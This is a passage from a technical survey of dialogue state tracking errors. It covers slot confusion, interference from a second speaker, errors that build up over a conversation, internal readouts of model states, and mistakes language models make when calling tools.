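Most swaps within the taxi and hotel domains were between slots that take the same kind of value, such as the taxi's departure and arrival times. Attractions have only an area, a name and a type, so a plausible misplaced value has to come from another domain. Trains don't fit this explanation, since they have the same pairs of times and places as taxis.

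Trackers do confuse train departure and arrival times, though. In an example from Luo and colleagues, T5DST, which had not been trained on the train domain, correctly recorded Ely as the destination and eight as the number of people, but gave 13:30 as both the departure time and the arrival time. A lack of similar examples cannot be the whole reason, because T5DST had trained on the taxi domain, which has both slots. Luo and colleagues blame its weak use of the slot description, the only part of the input that differs between the two questions.

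Li and colleagues offer another explanation. If a user mentions 13:10 and 15:15, a person knows the earlier time must be the departure, but their tracker had no such understanding of time or numbers. They suggest training a model to rank times and numbers but did not try it.

The design of these trackers may also contribute. Both T5DST and the GPT-2 tracker answer a separate question for each slot, so neither can check whether it has already used 13:30 for another slot. Separate questions worked well for GPT-3.5 in Feng and colleagues' test, but their measure ignores spurious values, so it would not penalise the model for copying a departure time into an arrival slot that should be empty.

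Knowing that departure comes before arrival helps only when the user gives both times. Even then, a program that took the earlier clock time as the departure would get a journey from 23:50 to 00:20 wrong, because it crosses midnight. The visitor gives only one time for her taxi, so the tracker has to rely on her wording. In one MultiWOZ conversation, a user wants a train "after 18:00", which makes 18:00 a departure time, whereas "by 18:00" would have made it an arrival time.

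Some confusions are cruder. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user books a hotel called Cityroomz for five people from Wednesday, and HiCoLoRA enters "cityroomz" as both the day and the number of people. They classify this as confusion between domains, but all the slots belong to the hotel domain. Unlike the two train times, a hotel name, a day and a number are different types of value, so checking that the number of people is a number would catch the mistake.

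### Similar slots in different domains

Li and colleagues report that when restaurants, attractions or trains were held out, the GPT-2 tracker tended to take values from other domains in the conversation, such as names, price ranges and numbers of guests. Names are hard partly because some, such as "Bridge" or "The Place", don't look like names. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues had also found many mix-ups between name slots with an earlier tracker, MA-DST.

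HiCoLoRA made a second mistake of this kind in the conversation about Pizza Hut Fen Ditton, where it also split the restaurant's name between the food and name slots. After booking a table, the user asks for a guesthouse in the north and accepts the assistant's suggestion of Acorn Guest House. Zhang and colleagues report that HiCoLoRA then recorded "pizza hut fen ditton" as the hotel's name.

The label for the hotel's name, "a and b guest house", does not match the conversation either, so HiCoLoRA would have been marked wrong even if it had answered "acorn guest house". Its actual answer is still a clear case of confusion, because it put a restaurant's name in a hotel slot.

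The name probably made the first mistake more likely, because "Pizza hut" sounds like a type of food and Fen Ditton is a village near Cambridge. The same tracker did better with a less familiar name in another conversation, where a user asks for a restaurant called Nusha, which later turns out to be an attraction. HiCoLoRA recorded Nusha as an attraction and correctly gave the restaurant slot to Saffron Brasserie, which came up later. These cases do not show how often either outcome occurs, because Zhang and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

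Trackers may confuse domains more often than their errors show, because people often want the same thing in both. In the Pizza Hut conversation, the table and the room are labelled with the same day and number of people, so a tracker that copied both values from the restaurant to the hotel would get them right. The Cityroomz user needs five train tickets, the same number as for the hotel, but wants to travel on Friday, while the hotel booking is for Wednesday. A tracker that copied the hotel's details to the train would get only the day wrong.

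### When a second person joins in

Models can also record the wrong value when someone other than the main user speaks. Song and colleagues tested this by adding remarks from a friend to the 1,000 test conversations of MultiWOZ 2.1. For each turn, GPT-4o chose a type of remark, such as a statement or a request, and wrote a remark of fewer than 20 words. It was not allowed to introduce new requirements. A further check rejected remarks that conflicted with the labels, and after three failed attempts no remark was added to that turn. The correct state therefore stayed the same, and the models were instructed to track only the main user.

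All five models did worse with the friend present:

| Model | Average JGA, one user (%) | Change with a second speaker (points) | Change on trains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.8 | −3.5 | −7.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1 | −3.3 | −6.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35.3 | −2.3 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5 | −1.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.0 | −1.1 | −1.8 |

Every model's score fell in every domain, so the overall pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. Song and colleagues stress that the two strongest models lost the most, but models with higher scores also have more points to lose. Gemini lost the largest share of its original score, almost 7%.

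In one conversation, the user asks about Warkworth House. The model recorded the hotel's name at first, but left it out when a friend's remark expressing curiosity about the hotel's history was added. In another, the user asks for a Mediterranean restaurant, and the friend suggests exploring "top-notch options in the center". The model correctly recorded the food but added "dontcare" for the area. Song and colleagues treat this as a failure to keep the speakers apart. The friend's remark seems to express a preference for the centre, which the rules should have prevented, but "dontcare" is wrong whichever speaker the model was following.

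Three people reviewed 100 of the conversations and judged that the added remarks left the slot values unchanged in 94.5% of cases. They were strict enough to mark the parking slot as inconsistent when the friend wanted free parking "for both of us", because the remark might mean a second parking space. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points on 100 conversations without such inconsistencies, so flawed remarks do not explain the drop.

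The detailed results are harder to believe than the overall drop in JGA, and they do not reliably show what kind of mistake the second speaker causes. GPT-4o's accuracy on values copied from the user's message reportedly fell from 90.6% to 50.0%. At that accuracy, if errors were independent, a turn with three copied values would have all three right only one time in eight. Yet GPT-4o's JGA fell by only 3.5 points. Claude's JGA dropped almost as much, although its accuracy on copied values fell by just 0.3 points.

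### Yes/no slots

A tracker can copy most slot values from the conversation. In *A Dual Prompt Learning Framework for Few-Shot Dialogue State Tracking*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2022) found that 89.4% of MultiWOZ's values appear there word for word. This closely agrees with Li and colleagues, who counted 10.8% as implicit. Parking and internet are difficult because their values almost never appear word for word.

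Yang and colleagues' tracker works in reverse. It first generates the values in a turn, then names the slot for each value, given the conversation. For "London", the input ends with "value = London, slot =", and the correct continuation is "destination". The tracker gets no list of slots to choose from, so for a held-out domain it has to generate slot names that were absent from its MultiWOZ training data.

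With hotels held out, these are the shares of slots it named correctly once it had the right value:

| Hotel slot | In another MultiWOZ domain | Correctly named (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Area | yes | 96.9 |
| Nights | no | over 87 |
| Stars | no | over 87 |
| Parking | no | 84.3 |
| Internet | no | 73.2 |

In "5 nights", the word "nights" identifies the slot that 5 belongs to. The value "yes" fits parking and internet equally well, so the tracker has to use the rest of the conversation to determine the slot. It usually did this correctly with only 117 million parameters. But its base model had already been trained on SGD, which includes hotel services, so it may have encountered these concepts before.

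The figures also leave out every case where the tracker failed to produce "yes". Finding the values seems to be the harder step. Even with a quarter of MultiWOZ's training data, the tracker generated every value correctly in only 65% of turns.

Song and colleagues' second-speaker study provides more recent results, from general-purpose models. For the original conversations with one user, they report accuracy separately for each kind of value. The "yes" and "no" columns cover hotel parking and internet, the only yes/no slots in MultiWOZ.

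| Model | Copied from the user (%) | Yes (%) | No (%) | No preference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.6 | 96.6 | 89.7 | 74.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.6 | 66.8 | 87.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.8 | 60.8 | 57.2 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 39.4 | 29.0 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.7 | 26.7 | 23.4 | 4.7 |

Three of the five models were more accurate when the answer was "yes" than when they could copy the answer, so the lack of a phrase to copy was not a major obstacle for them. Claude was the exception among the stronger models. It missed a third of the "yes" values despite having the best hotel score of the five. Gemini missed almost four in five of the values it could have copied, so its low figures have little to do with yes/no slots in particular.

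These results may overstate GPT-4o's performance. The prompt describes the parking slot as "does the hotel have parking", so a model that follows this wording literally may output "yes" when the assistant merely mentions parking. The "yes" column omits these spurious values because it counts only turns where "yes" is correct.

ChatGPT was slightly weaker on yes/no slots than the supervised tracker TripPy in a 2023 test by Heck and colleagues. TripPy had trained on hotel conversations, so the small gap is a good result for a model without that training.

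### Paraphrases and values outside the list

When a user paraphrases a value, the tracker can copy the user's wording instead of recording the permitted value. One user asked ChatGPT for a "high-end" Mexican restaurant, and it recorded the price range as "high-end" instead of "expensive". Heck and colleagues listed the permitted values in their prompt, and ChatGPT ignored such lists for only 0.1% of the values it had to extract from the conversation. They did not test ChatGPT without the list, so it is unclear how much of this success was due to the list and how much to ChatGPT's grasp of synonyms.

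Software can detect that "high-end" is not a permitted price range and could then prompt the model to choose again. Misreading "high-end" as "moderate" would be worse for the user, because "moderate" is permitted and the error would go undetected.

Open slots have no list to check against, so unfamiliar names and unusual details are a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues report that HiCoLoRA also performs poorly on rare values, such as an attraction's entrance fee and a train's ID number. Neither is among the 30 slots in the standard MultiWOZ test, since users ask the assistant for these details rather than giving them as requirements for the tracker to record. Zhang and colleagues' hotel examples, stars and internet, are in the test, but the paper gives no error rates for them. There is therefore little evidence that rare values cause mistakes independently of the slot being new.

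### What reduced the confusion

Training on more varied conversations had the clearest effect. When Li and colleagues added SGD conversations to their training data, errors fell by the following amounts:

| Kind of error | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|
| One categorical slot gets another's value | 63 |
| All errors on time slots | 32 |
| All errors on categorical slots | 9.7 |
| All errors on open slots | 6.9 |

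The tracker is never given the values a categorical slot permits, so it must have become better at using the questions to tell slots apart. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to SGD's wider range of categorical slots; they count 43, against 11 in MultiWOZ.

The 63% fall in confusion is less impressive given that errors on categorical slots fell by only 9.7% overall. If no other error on these slots became more common, confusion made up at most 0.097 / 0.63, or about 15%, of the original errors. Ignored slots were a much bigger problem for this type, as the breakdown of the tracker's errors in the previous section also showed.

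The 32% covers every kind of error on times, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from distinguishing departure times from arrival times. Times make up a smaller share of the slots in SGD than in MultiWOZ, but SGD includes buses and flights, which give the tracker more practice with this distinction.

Lists of permitted values help a model tell two slots apart only if the slots accept different values. A list can rule out "museum" as a hotel type, but it can't show whether "north" refers to a hotel or a restaurant, and a list of clock times would not separate departure from arrival. Lists can also lower accuracy on some slots, as they did for T5DST, and stronger models seem to need them less.

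Another method, CAPID (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2024), makes the slot's question more specific by rewriting it to fit the conversation. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, GPT-4 first writes such questions, and a smaller T5 model learns from them to write its own. A second T5 model then answers them. For the visitor's taxi, a general question about the arrival time might become one about when she needs to be at the Playhouse, which is harder to answer with a pickup time.

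CAPID also uses a form of contrastive decoding. In general, this technique compares a model's predictions under two conditions and favours answers that the right condition makes more likely. A simple version scores a value v as

score(v) = P(v | conversation, right question) / P(v | conversation, other question)

Suppose the visitor wants her taxi at 18:45 and the tracker has to fill in "arrive by". These invented probabilities show how the comparison could correct it:

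| Answer | Asked about arrival | Asked about departure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| none | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |

Without the comparison, the tracker would fill the slot with 18:45, because that is more likely than "none". But 18:45 is even more likely as a departure time, so the comparison gives "none" the higher score and the slot correctly stays empty.

The published comparison between CAPID and HiCoLoRA does not show whether this reduces slot confusion, because Zhang and colleagues report only JGA, which counts all kinds of errors together and reflects the combined effect of CAPID's two parts. They report an average for CAPID of 40.7% with a small tracker and 50.1% with a larger one. HiCoLoRA averages 40.8% with the small tracker. Neither CAPID average matches the five domain scores listed beside it, which average 39.1% and 51.6% respectively.

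Reversing the task, so that the tracker starts from a value and names its slot, may also help. T5DST could give 13:30 twice because it filled each slot separately, whereas a reversed tracker has to choose one slot for 13:30. Yang and colleagues also train their tracker in the usual direction, from slot to value, because a correct slot should lead back to the same value. When they trained on 1% of MultiWOZ, leaving out this slot-to-value training lowered JGA from 33.7% to 29.5%. However, that test used training examples from every domain and did not count slot confusions separately.

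### Which confusions remain in newer models?

The trackers that mixed up departure and arrival times had 60 million and 355 million parameters. Today's large models can easily work out which of two clock times is earlier, so that part of the problem was a limit of small models. Small size probably also explains why HiCoLoRA entered "cityroomz" as a number of people. HiCoLoRA dates from 2025, but the version that made this mistake uses a language model of about 60 million parameters. Current models need a separate test on the harder case, in which the user gives one time and the wording leaves unclear whether it is for departure or arrival.

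GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, the larger models that Pyun and colleagues analysed in 2025, left out slots or added ones without any basis more often than they confused one slot with another. Both models are some way behind the current state of the art.

The second-speaker results involve stronger models, though all are from 2024. They suggest that a capable model can still attach a remark to the wrong person's request. But the loss was only a few points, and the friend's remarks were artificial. Real companions disagree and change each other's minds, which would make the task harder but would also change the correct state.

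The most recent evidence is about intents (what a user wants to do), not slots. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 requests from the MASSIVE dataset. Labelling a request to play music as a question about music was the most common error for 21 of the models and among the top three for 26. The paper attributes this mainly to the labels, which are both about music and come without definitions or examples to distinguish them. That explanation is plausible because so many different models make the same mistake.

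The paper suggests putting definitions in the prompt, or reporting a second score that treats the two labels as one. For slots, only the definitions would help the user, because a tracker that confuses a taxi's departure time with its arrival time will book the wrong taxi even if the scoring ignores the mistake.

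## Why do errors build up over a conversation?

A tracker's accuracy can fall sharply over a conversation. Li and colleagues measured their GPT-2 tracker turn by turn in the zero-shot setting. It had every slot right 61% of the time on the first turn, 46% on the second and 5.7% after seven turns, about the length of an average MultiWOZ conversation.

The decline is fairly steady. The score falls by a quarter between the first and second turns, then from 46% to 5.7% over the next six, an average loss of about 29% of the remaining score per turn. This is roughly what we would expect if every turn carried a similar risk of a new mistake and the tracker almost never corrected an old one. The early scores are probably inflated, though, because the user may not have mentioned the held-out domain in the first turn or two. Conversations that reach an eighth turn also tend to be more complicated than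 those that end after four.

### Three causes

One cause is that the tracker has more slots to get right as the conversation goes on. In the Linden House conversation, the visitor has filled three slots after her first turn, seven after her second and ten after her third. If a tracker gets each filled slot right 90% of the time, independently, and never fills a slot that should be empty, its chance of a perfect state falls from 73% to 48% to 35%, even if the later turns are no harder. STAR, a supervised tracker from *Slot Self-Attentive Dialogue State Tracking* (2021), shows a difference of this kind, with a JGA of about 67% on conversations about a single domain and 55% on those that covered several.

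Mistakes also persist from turn to turn. If a tracker records Saturday instead of Friday in turn 2, the state is still wrong in turns 3 and 4, even if the tracker handles the taxi correctly. A tracker that receives its own previous state as input may just copy the mistake. Li and colleagues' tracker rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so it could in principle correct itself, but it may well misread the same sentence in the same way. Kim and colleagues examined the 642 of 999 MultiWOZ test conversations in which the final state was wrong, and found that the first wrong state usually came near the beginning.

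Later requests also depend on earlier turns. The visitor's first message contains everything the tracker needs to interpret it. In turn 3, she asks for a taxi from "the hotel", and the tracker has to find the name Linden House in the assistant's reply to her first message.

### Supplying the correct earlier state

Researchers can estimate how much error carries over from earlier turns by giving the tracker the correct state from the previous turn, so that it only has to get the current turn's changes right. *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (2019) reports this test for SOM-DST, a tracker that decides for each slot whether to keep the old value or update it. SOM-DST was wrong in 47% of turns when it used its own previous state and in 19% when it was given the correct one, a reduction of about 60%. In both cases, the component that decides whether to keep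 or update a slot contributed to at least 90% of the error, while the component that writes new values contributed to only about 20%.

STAR's accuracy normally fell from turn to turn, but it stayed fairly stable when the researchers supplied the correct state from the previous turn. This suggests that later messages are not much harder to interpret than earlier ones.

SOM-DST and STAR were both trained on all five domains. The nearest zero-shot equivalent is the earlier result from *ESAinsTOD*, whose score on MultiWOZ rose from 26.9% to 63.0% when it was given correct previous states, roughly halving the share of turns it got wrong. This gain probably overstates the harm done by the model's own earlier mistakes, because correct states also show a zero-shot tracker how MultiWOZ's annotators write things down.

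None of these experiments can separate inherited mistakes from the sheer number of slots, since the correct state supplies every old value for free.

*Diable* (2023), a tracker that edits a table of slots and values, gives some idea of which mistakes carry over to later turns. The two main sources of these inherited errors were slots it failed to recognise as filled and slots it filled with the wrong value, which together accounted for more than 60% of all its mistakes. Entries that the schema does not allow made up less than 2%, so deleting them at each turn raised JGA by less than a point. A schema check helped far more with the untrained models that Dokme and Heck studied, which had not learned the permitted slots from training data.

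*MoNET* (2022) uses the term "state momentum" for a wrong state that results from leaving the previous prediction unchanged. The old value may have been right at first, like the visitor's 18:45 taxi, or wrong from the start, like a hotel booking for Saturday.

Prompted models also carry over errors from earlier turns. Pyun and colleagues sorted the errors of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 into seven types and found that errors from earlier turns were significantly more frequent than new ones. On SGD, with labelled examples in its prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 got the change in a single turn right 54.4% of the time, but the whole state only 16.8% of the time. If each change were right independently of the others and the model never repaired a mistake, the whole state would be right on 54% of first turns and 16% of third turns, and would average 12% over a ten-turn conversation. The accumulation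 of errors is therefore enough to explain a score as low as 16.8%.

### Teaching a tracker to leave old values alone

Li and colleagues' tracker answers every question from scratch at every turn, so it can also get a value wrong after getting it right earlier. To measure the effect, they added an oracle with access to the correct answers, which discarded the tracker's prediction whenever the state did not need updating. Average JGA rose by about five points.

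A real tracker has no oracle, so they trained theirs to make the same decision. Whenever a slot's value stays the same, the correct output in the training data is "carried over" instead of the value. At test time, software replaces "carried over" with the tracker's last prediction for that slot. For the visitor's hotel booking, the correct outputs for the day would be "Friday" in turn 2 and "carried over" in turns 3 and 4. The tracker can also carry over an empty slot.

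These are the zero-shot results with the smaller GPT-2:

| Held-out domain | JGA without carry-over (%) | JGA with carry-over (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 24.3 | 30.8 | 6.4 |
| Attraction | 23.7 | 28.5 | 4.8 |
| Restaurant | 21.1 | 24.0 | 3.0 |
| Hotel | 18.5 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| Taxi | 59.1 | 59.3 | 0.2 |

The average gain was 3.1 points, a good part of the oracle's gain. Wrong values fell by 31% and spurious values by 36%. The improvement was largest in the second and third turns, at about seven points. Li and colleagues suggest that the tracker uses "carried over" when a slot's value is uncertain, which lets it fall back on a prediction from a turn where the user mentioned the value directly.

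Carrying a value over protects it from later misreadings, but it also preserves values that were wrong to begin with. In the carry-over model, 78% of errors came from earlier turns. If each error begins once and then persists, the average error affects about 4.5 turns (1 / (1 − 0.78)), which is most of a typical conversation. The oracle's modest gain is consistent with this, because knowing when to leave a slot alone cannot correct a value that was wrong when first recorded.

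A tracker therefore needs a way to revisit its decisions. *MoNET* describes a 2021 method that makes two passes at each turn. It predicts a temporary state, then uses that state as input to predict the final one, so it can correct its mistakes.

### Values that come from somewhere else

In January 2023, ChatGPT missed some of the assistant's suggestions that users had accepted. It also had trouble with references, where one slot takes its value from another, as when a taxi's destination is the restaurant the user has just booked. Heck and colleagues found that it detected about 65% of references. Of those, it resolved about 23% incorrectly and got another 13% wrong for other reasons, so only about 42% of all references ended up with the right value (0.65 × 0.64).

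After discussing a hotel and a restaurant, one user asked for a taxi to reach the restaurant by the booked time. ChatGPT entered "restaurant" as the departure point and "hotel" as the destination. It linked the taxi's slots to places already discussed, but filled them with common nouns instead of names. The label gives the names, La Mimosa and the Gonville Hotel. It also has the taxi leaving from the restaurant, although the user asked to be taken there.

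Supervised trackers struggle with references as well. In STAR's comparison, TripPy scored 37.5% on taxis, even though it had trained on taxi conversations, and at least 50% on every other domain. It was weak on the taxi's departure and destination. STAR scored 66.7% on taxis. It shares information among the representations of all the slots before choosing any values, so it can use information about the restaurant's name when it chooses the taxi's destination. The two trackers differ in other ways too, so this mechanism may not explain the whole gap.

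Labelled examples help a great deal with slots that require the tracker to resolve a reference. Pyun and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on a version of MultiWOZ that marks these slots. With one example to show the output format, the model got fewer than half of them right. When it could draw on 5% of the training data for examples, it got more than 80% right using the same format. Resolving references hardly depends on the domain, so this large improvement suggests that the model could often resolve "the hotel" but needed examples showing that it should output the hotel's name.

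### What the model represents when it acts

Dokme and Heck looked for the cause inside eight open models, using MultiWOZ and SGD. Their main tool was the linear readout, the kind of classifier they also used to detect omitted slots. It is a simple formula that tries to extract one piece of information from the vector that represents a position in the text. For a slot such as hotel parking, it has the form

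P(slot is filled) = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the model's vector at some position, w and b are weights learned from labelled conversations, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The language model itself does not change. If the readout works on new conversations, the vector must contain the information in an easily accessible form.

At the last position before the model writes a database query, readouts identified the active domain with F1 scores of 93% to 98%, even more reliably than they identified the filled slots. For 3,255 exact values that users had mentioned three turns earlier, a readout just before the query identified the value in only 18% to 31% of cases, compared with 96% to 99% for a readout at the original mention.

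Some of that gap is unsurprising, since the words themselves appear at the original mention. But adding the slot's name to the query made the values easier to read, raising accuracy at the next position to between 62% and 94%, depending on the model. In the smaller Qwen, this worked for categorical slots but much less well for names, times and booking numbers. The models seem to keep a rough list of which slots are filled and to look up most values only when they need to write them.

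A readout shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Dokme and Heck blocked attention from every later position to the words where the user had given a value. The share of correct values fell from 47–61% to 20–24%, while blocking other stretches of the same length changed accuracy by less than a point. Blocking the value words hardly changed the slot readouts, so the models still represented the slot as filled but had lost access to its value.

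Another experiment replaced the models' representation of a value with the one from a matching conversation in which the user had asked for something else. The models produced the other conversation's value in 9% to 12% of cases before the swap and in 58% to 67% after it.

### When the user changes a value

All this makes revisions risky, because a model that looks up values where the user typed them can still find the old one. Dokme and Heck tested 304 cases in SGD where a user changed a value. The readouts could recover the old value at its original mention almost as accurately as the new value at its own. But just before the model acted, a readout could identify which of the two was current with only 48% to 58% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

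The earlier attention-blocking test showed that a replaced value keeps some influence, and that influence lasts. In the turn where the user made the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, four of them depended more on the old mention, and the other four showed no clear difference. The models had not necessarily gone back to the old value, because either speaker might have repeated the new one in the meantime, and the models could still read those repetitions.

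When a value changes during a conversation, the models usually use the current one. In simulated conversations, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen put the outdated value in its query after 29 of 753 changes (about 4%), and the 8-billion-parameter Llama did so after 121 of 884 (about 14%). Blocking the outdated mention corrected 17 of 28 such errors for Qwen and 47 of 121 for Llama, while blocking unrelated text corrected about one in ten or fewer. Outdated values therefore cause some errors, but omissions are a bigger problem.

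### Why models omit slots

Dokme and Heck sorted the omissions of six other models in the same way as Qwen 7B's, and the proportions varied widely:

| Model | Omitted slots | Slot not detected (%) | Slot detected, wrong value favoured (%) | Slot detected, wrong value not favoured (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 687 | 33.5 | 5.5 | 28.7 | 32.3 |
| Llama 8B | 365 | 41.6 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 31.0 |
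| Mistral 7B | 173 | 35.3 | 6.4 | 11.0 | 47.4 |
| OLMo 7B | 314 | 18.5 | 2.5 | 55.1 | 23.9 |
| OLMo 32B | 133 | 41.4 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 72B | 424 | 35.1 | 8.5 | 30.9 | 25.5 |
| Llama 70B | 780 | 38.2 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 41.2 |

In about a quarter of the omissions across all seven models, the model appeared to represent the slot correctly but then left it out of the query. For OLMo 7B, the share was more than half. Confusion about the slot's value was rare in every model. A third of the omissions fit no category, so the true shares could be quite different.

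The controller described earlier tries to correct cases where the model represents a slot but does not use it. It adds a missing slot if the readout gives it a probability above 0.70 and considers removing a slot if the probability is below 0.50. A program then searches the user's messages for the most recent value and keeps any slot that those messages still support.

Correct queries do not guarantee task success. Even with queries that the researchers built from the correct state, task success reached only 42.3%. The method raised it from 27.2% to 37.1%, about two-thirds of the gain possible with correct queries. A separate T5-small tracker trained on the same conversations had about the same task success (37.2%) but wrote fewer exactly correct queries (54.9%, against 62.1% for the method). The internal signals are therefore one good way to use labelled data, but not clearly better than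 an ordinary tracker at completing the user's task.

The method also works poorly for values that the assistant proposed, because it searches only the user's messages. On conversations written by people, it improved exact queries by 27.5 points where the user had stated every value, but by only 3.8 where some values came from the assistant. Of the 1,576 names it missed, 1,014 appeared only in the assistant's turns, typically because the user had said only "book it".

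A successful readout shows that a vector contains information, but only experiments such as attention blocking can show that the information affects what the model writes. A failed readout is even weaker evidence. When the readout picked the wrong one of two competing values, Llama 70B still chose the right one 82% of the time, so the model must have had the information in a form the readout missed. More flexible, nonlinear readouts did no better on the four models tested.

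The eight models have between 7 and 72 billion parameters and belong to the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 families. All are smaller and older than today's frontier models. Only the companies that run closed frontier models can inspect those models' vectors in this way.

### Do stronger models lose track too?

Outsiders can still measure how the frontier models behave. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, turned single-message problems into conversations of up to seven turns. During each conversation, the user twice reveals a new detail, twice revises an old one and twice switches to a related task. In dialogue-tracking terms, the user fills a slot, changes its value or moves to a new domain. The last turn always arrives at the original problem, so the right answer is the same in both versions:

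| Model | Maths, one message (%) | Maths, conversation (%) | Database queries, one message (%) | Database queries, conversation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 | 79.5 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 | 78.5 | 76.0 | 53.0 |

These models almost never fail the maths problems in their original form, so nearly all the loss must come from the conversation. In a separate maths test with four models, accuracy fell further as the number of changes grew. Tack and colleagues used scripted users and did not test slot filling, but the models from mid-2026 clearly had more trouble when a request arrived in pieces, although GPT 5.5 and Gemini lost far less on database queries than on maths.

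Errors seem to build up partly for the same reasons as in dialogue state trackers. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports that 15 models performed on average 39% worse in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones across six tasks. The models often made assumptions in early turns, tried to give a final answer too soon and then relied on that answer, which made early mistakes hard to recover from.

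An old mistake may also cause new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) planted errors in a model's record of its own earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at a later turn, and this happened with large models too. A method such as FnCTOD could be affected, because it leaves earlier function calls in the conversation as a pattern for later ones. But Qwen3 models that reason before answering had stable accuracy at turn 100 however many errors the history contained.

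As a conversation goes on, a model may forget current instructions more often without becoming more likely to return to withdrawn ones. *StateWise* (2026) tested whether a model follows rules, such as avoiding commas, while the user adds and withdraws them. Its compliance rate fell steadily from 88.7% in the first turn to 65.3% in the eighth. Withdrawn rules came back in 9% to 13% of later turns, but this rate did not rise over the conversation.

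An accurate, explicit record of the state can prevent much of the decline. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested three models on reasoning questions over up to 100 turns. In conversations where the questions did not get harder, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the full history, but 82% to 86% when a verified summary of the state replaced the history. A verified summary, like the correct previous state in the tracking experiments, contains no inherited mistakes, so a summary written by the model itself would probably help less.

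*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes that the models lack the ability to follow long conversations. It attributes their errors to a mismatch between what users say and how models interpret it, and points out that the simulated users in the 2025 study never corrected a wrong assumption. When another component rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clear, the models recovered much of their lost performance. The users in MultiWOZ can't correct the tracker either, because people wrote the conversations years before it made its mistakes. If an assistant wrongly confirmed a room for Saturday, a real visitor would probably object, and the tracker could then fix its mistake.

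## Do the same errors appear when models call unfamiliar tools?

A language model uses a tool, such as a taxi-booking service, by writing a call that contains the tool's name and its arguments (the information the tool needs). The model learns about the tool from a specification that names and describes each argument and may list its permitted values. A dialogue schema contains the same information, so a tool absent from training poses much the same problem as an unseen domain. FnCTOD relied on this similarity when it turned MultiWOZ's domains into functions.

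*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* compares SGD with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP lets an AI application connect to outside services and get a list of their tools while it is running. An SGD intent, such as booking a taxi, corresponds to an MCP tool, and required slots correspond to required arguments. Both formats include descriptions in ordinary language.

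One practical difference is that an assistant may have dozens of tools, whose specifications can fill 40–50% of the model's context window. Developers can save space by giving the model short summaries first, then the full specification of only the tool it picks, as FnCTOD does with domains.

### One taxi call and eight mistakes

Suppose the taxi service provides this specification:

```json
{
  "name": "book_taxi",
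  "description": "Book a taxi for one journey",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "departure": {"type": "string", "description": "name of the pickup place"},
      "destination": {"type": "string", "description": "name of the place to go to"},
      "leave_at": {"type": "string", "description": "pickup time"},
      "arrive_by": {"type": "string", "description": "latest arrival time"},
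      "car_size": {"type": "string", "enum": ["standard", "estate", "minibus"]}
    },
    "required": ["departure", "destination"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The "enum" line lists the permitted car sizes, and the last setting forbids any argument not listed. The visitor at Linden House wants an ordinary car to pick her up from the hotel at 18:45 and take her to the Playhouse. The correct call is:

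```json
{"name": "book_taxi",
 "arguments": {"departure": "Linden House", "destination": "Playhouse",
               "leave_at": "18:45", "car_size": "standard"}}
```

Each row below changes one thing in that call:

| Mistake | In the call | Equivalent in state tracking | Breaks the specification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument name | `"pickup_time": "18:45"` replaces `leave_at` | slot name not in the schema | yes |
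| Value outside the list | `"car_size": "ordinary"` | user's wording instead of a permitted value | yes |
| Required argument missing | no `destination` | ignored slot | yes |
| Optional argument missing | no `leave_at` | ignored slot | no |
| Extra argument | `"arrive_by": "19:15"` added | spurious value | no |
| Similar arguments confused | `"arrive_by": "18:45"` replaces `leave_at` | slot confusion | no |
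| Wrong permitted value | `"car_size": "minibus"` | wrong value | no |
| Reference not resolved | `"departure": "the hotel"` | wrong value | no |

Software can reject the first three calls automatically. The other five are valid, and most of them would probably produce a booking.

### Tracking a state for real services

*ToolDial* (Shim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) applied state tracking directly to tools. GPT-4o wrote its 11,111 conversations, which are based on 473 real APIs, the interfaces through which programs use online services. At each turn, the model under test must decide whether the API to call has been settled. If so, it must list all of that API's arguments and fill in those it has values for. As with joint goal accuracy, a state counts as correct only if every part of it is correct.

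GPT-4o got 81.4% of states right when the history included the correct earlier states and 67.8% when it did not. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 53.4% and 24.5%. These are its errors without the correct earlier states, before and after fine-tuning on ToolDial's training conversations:

| Error | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No state produced | 0 | 1,619 |
| API settled, but model leaves it open | 1,014 | 1 |
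| API still open, but model treats it as settled | 923 | 0 |
| Parts of the format missing | 319 | 103 |
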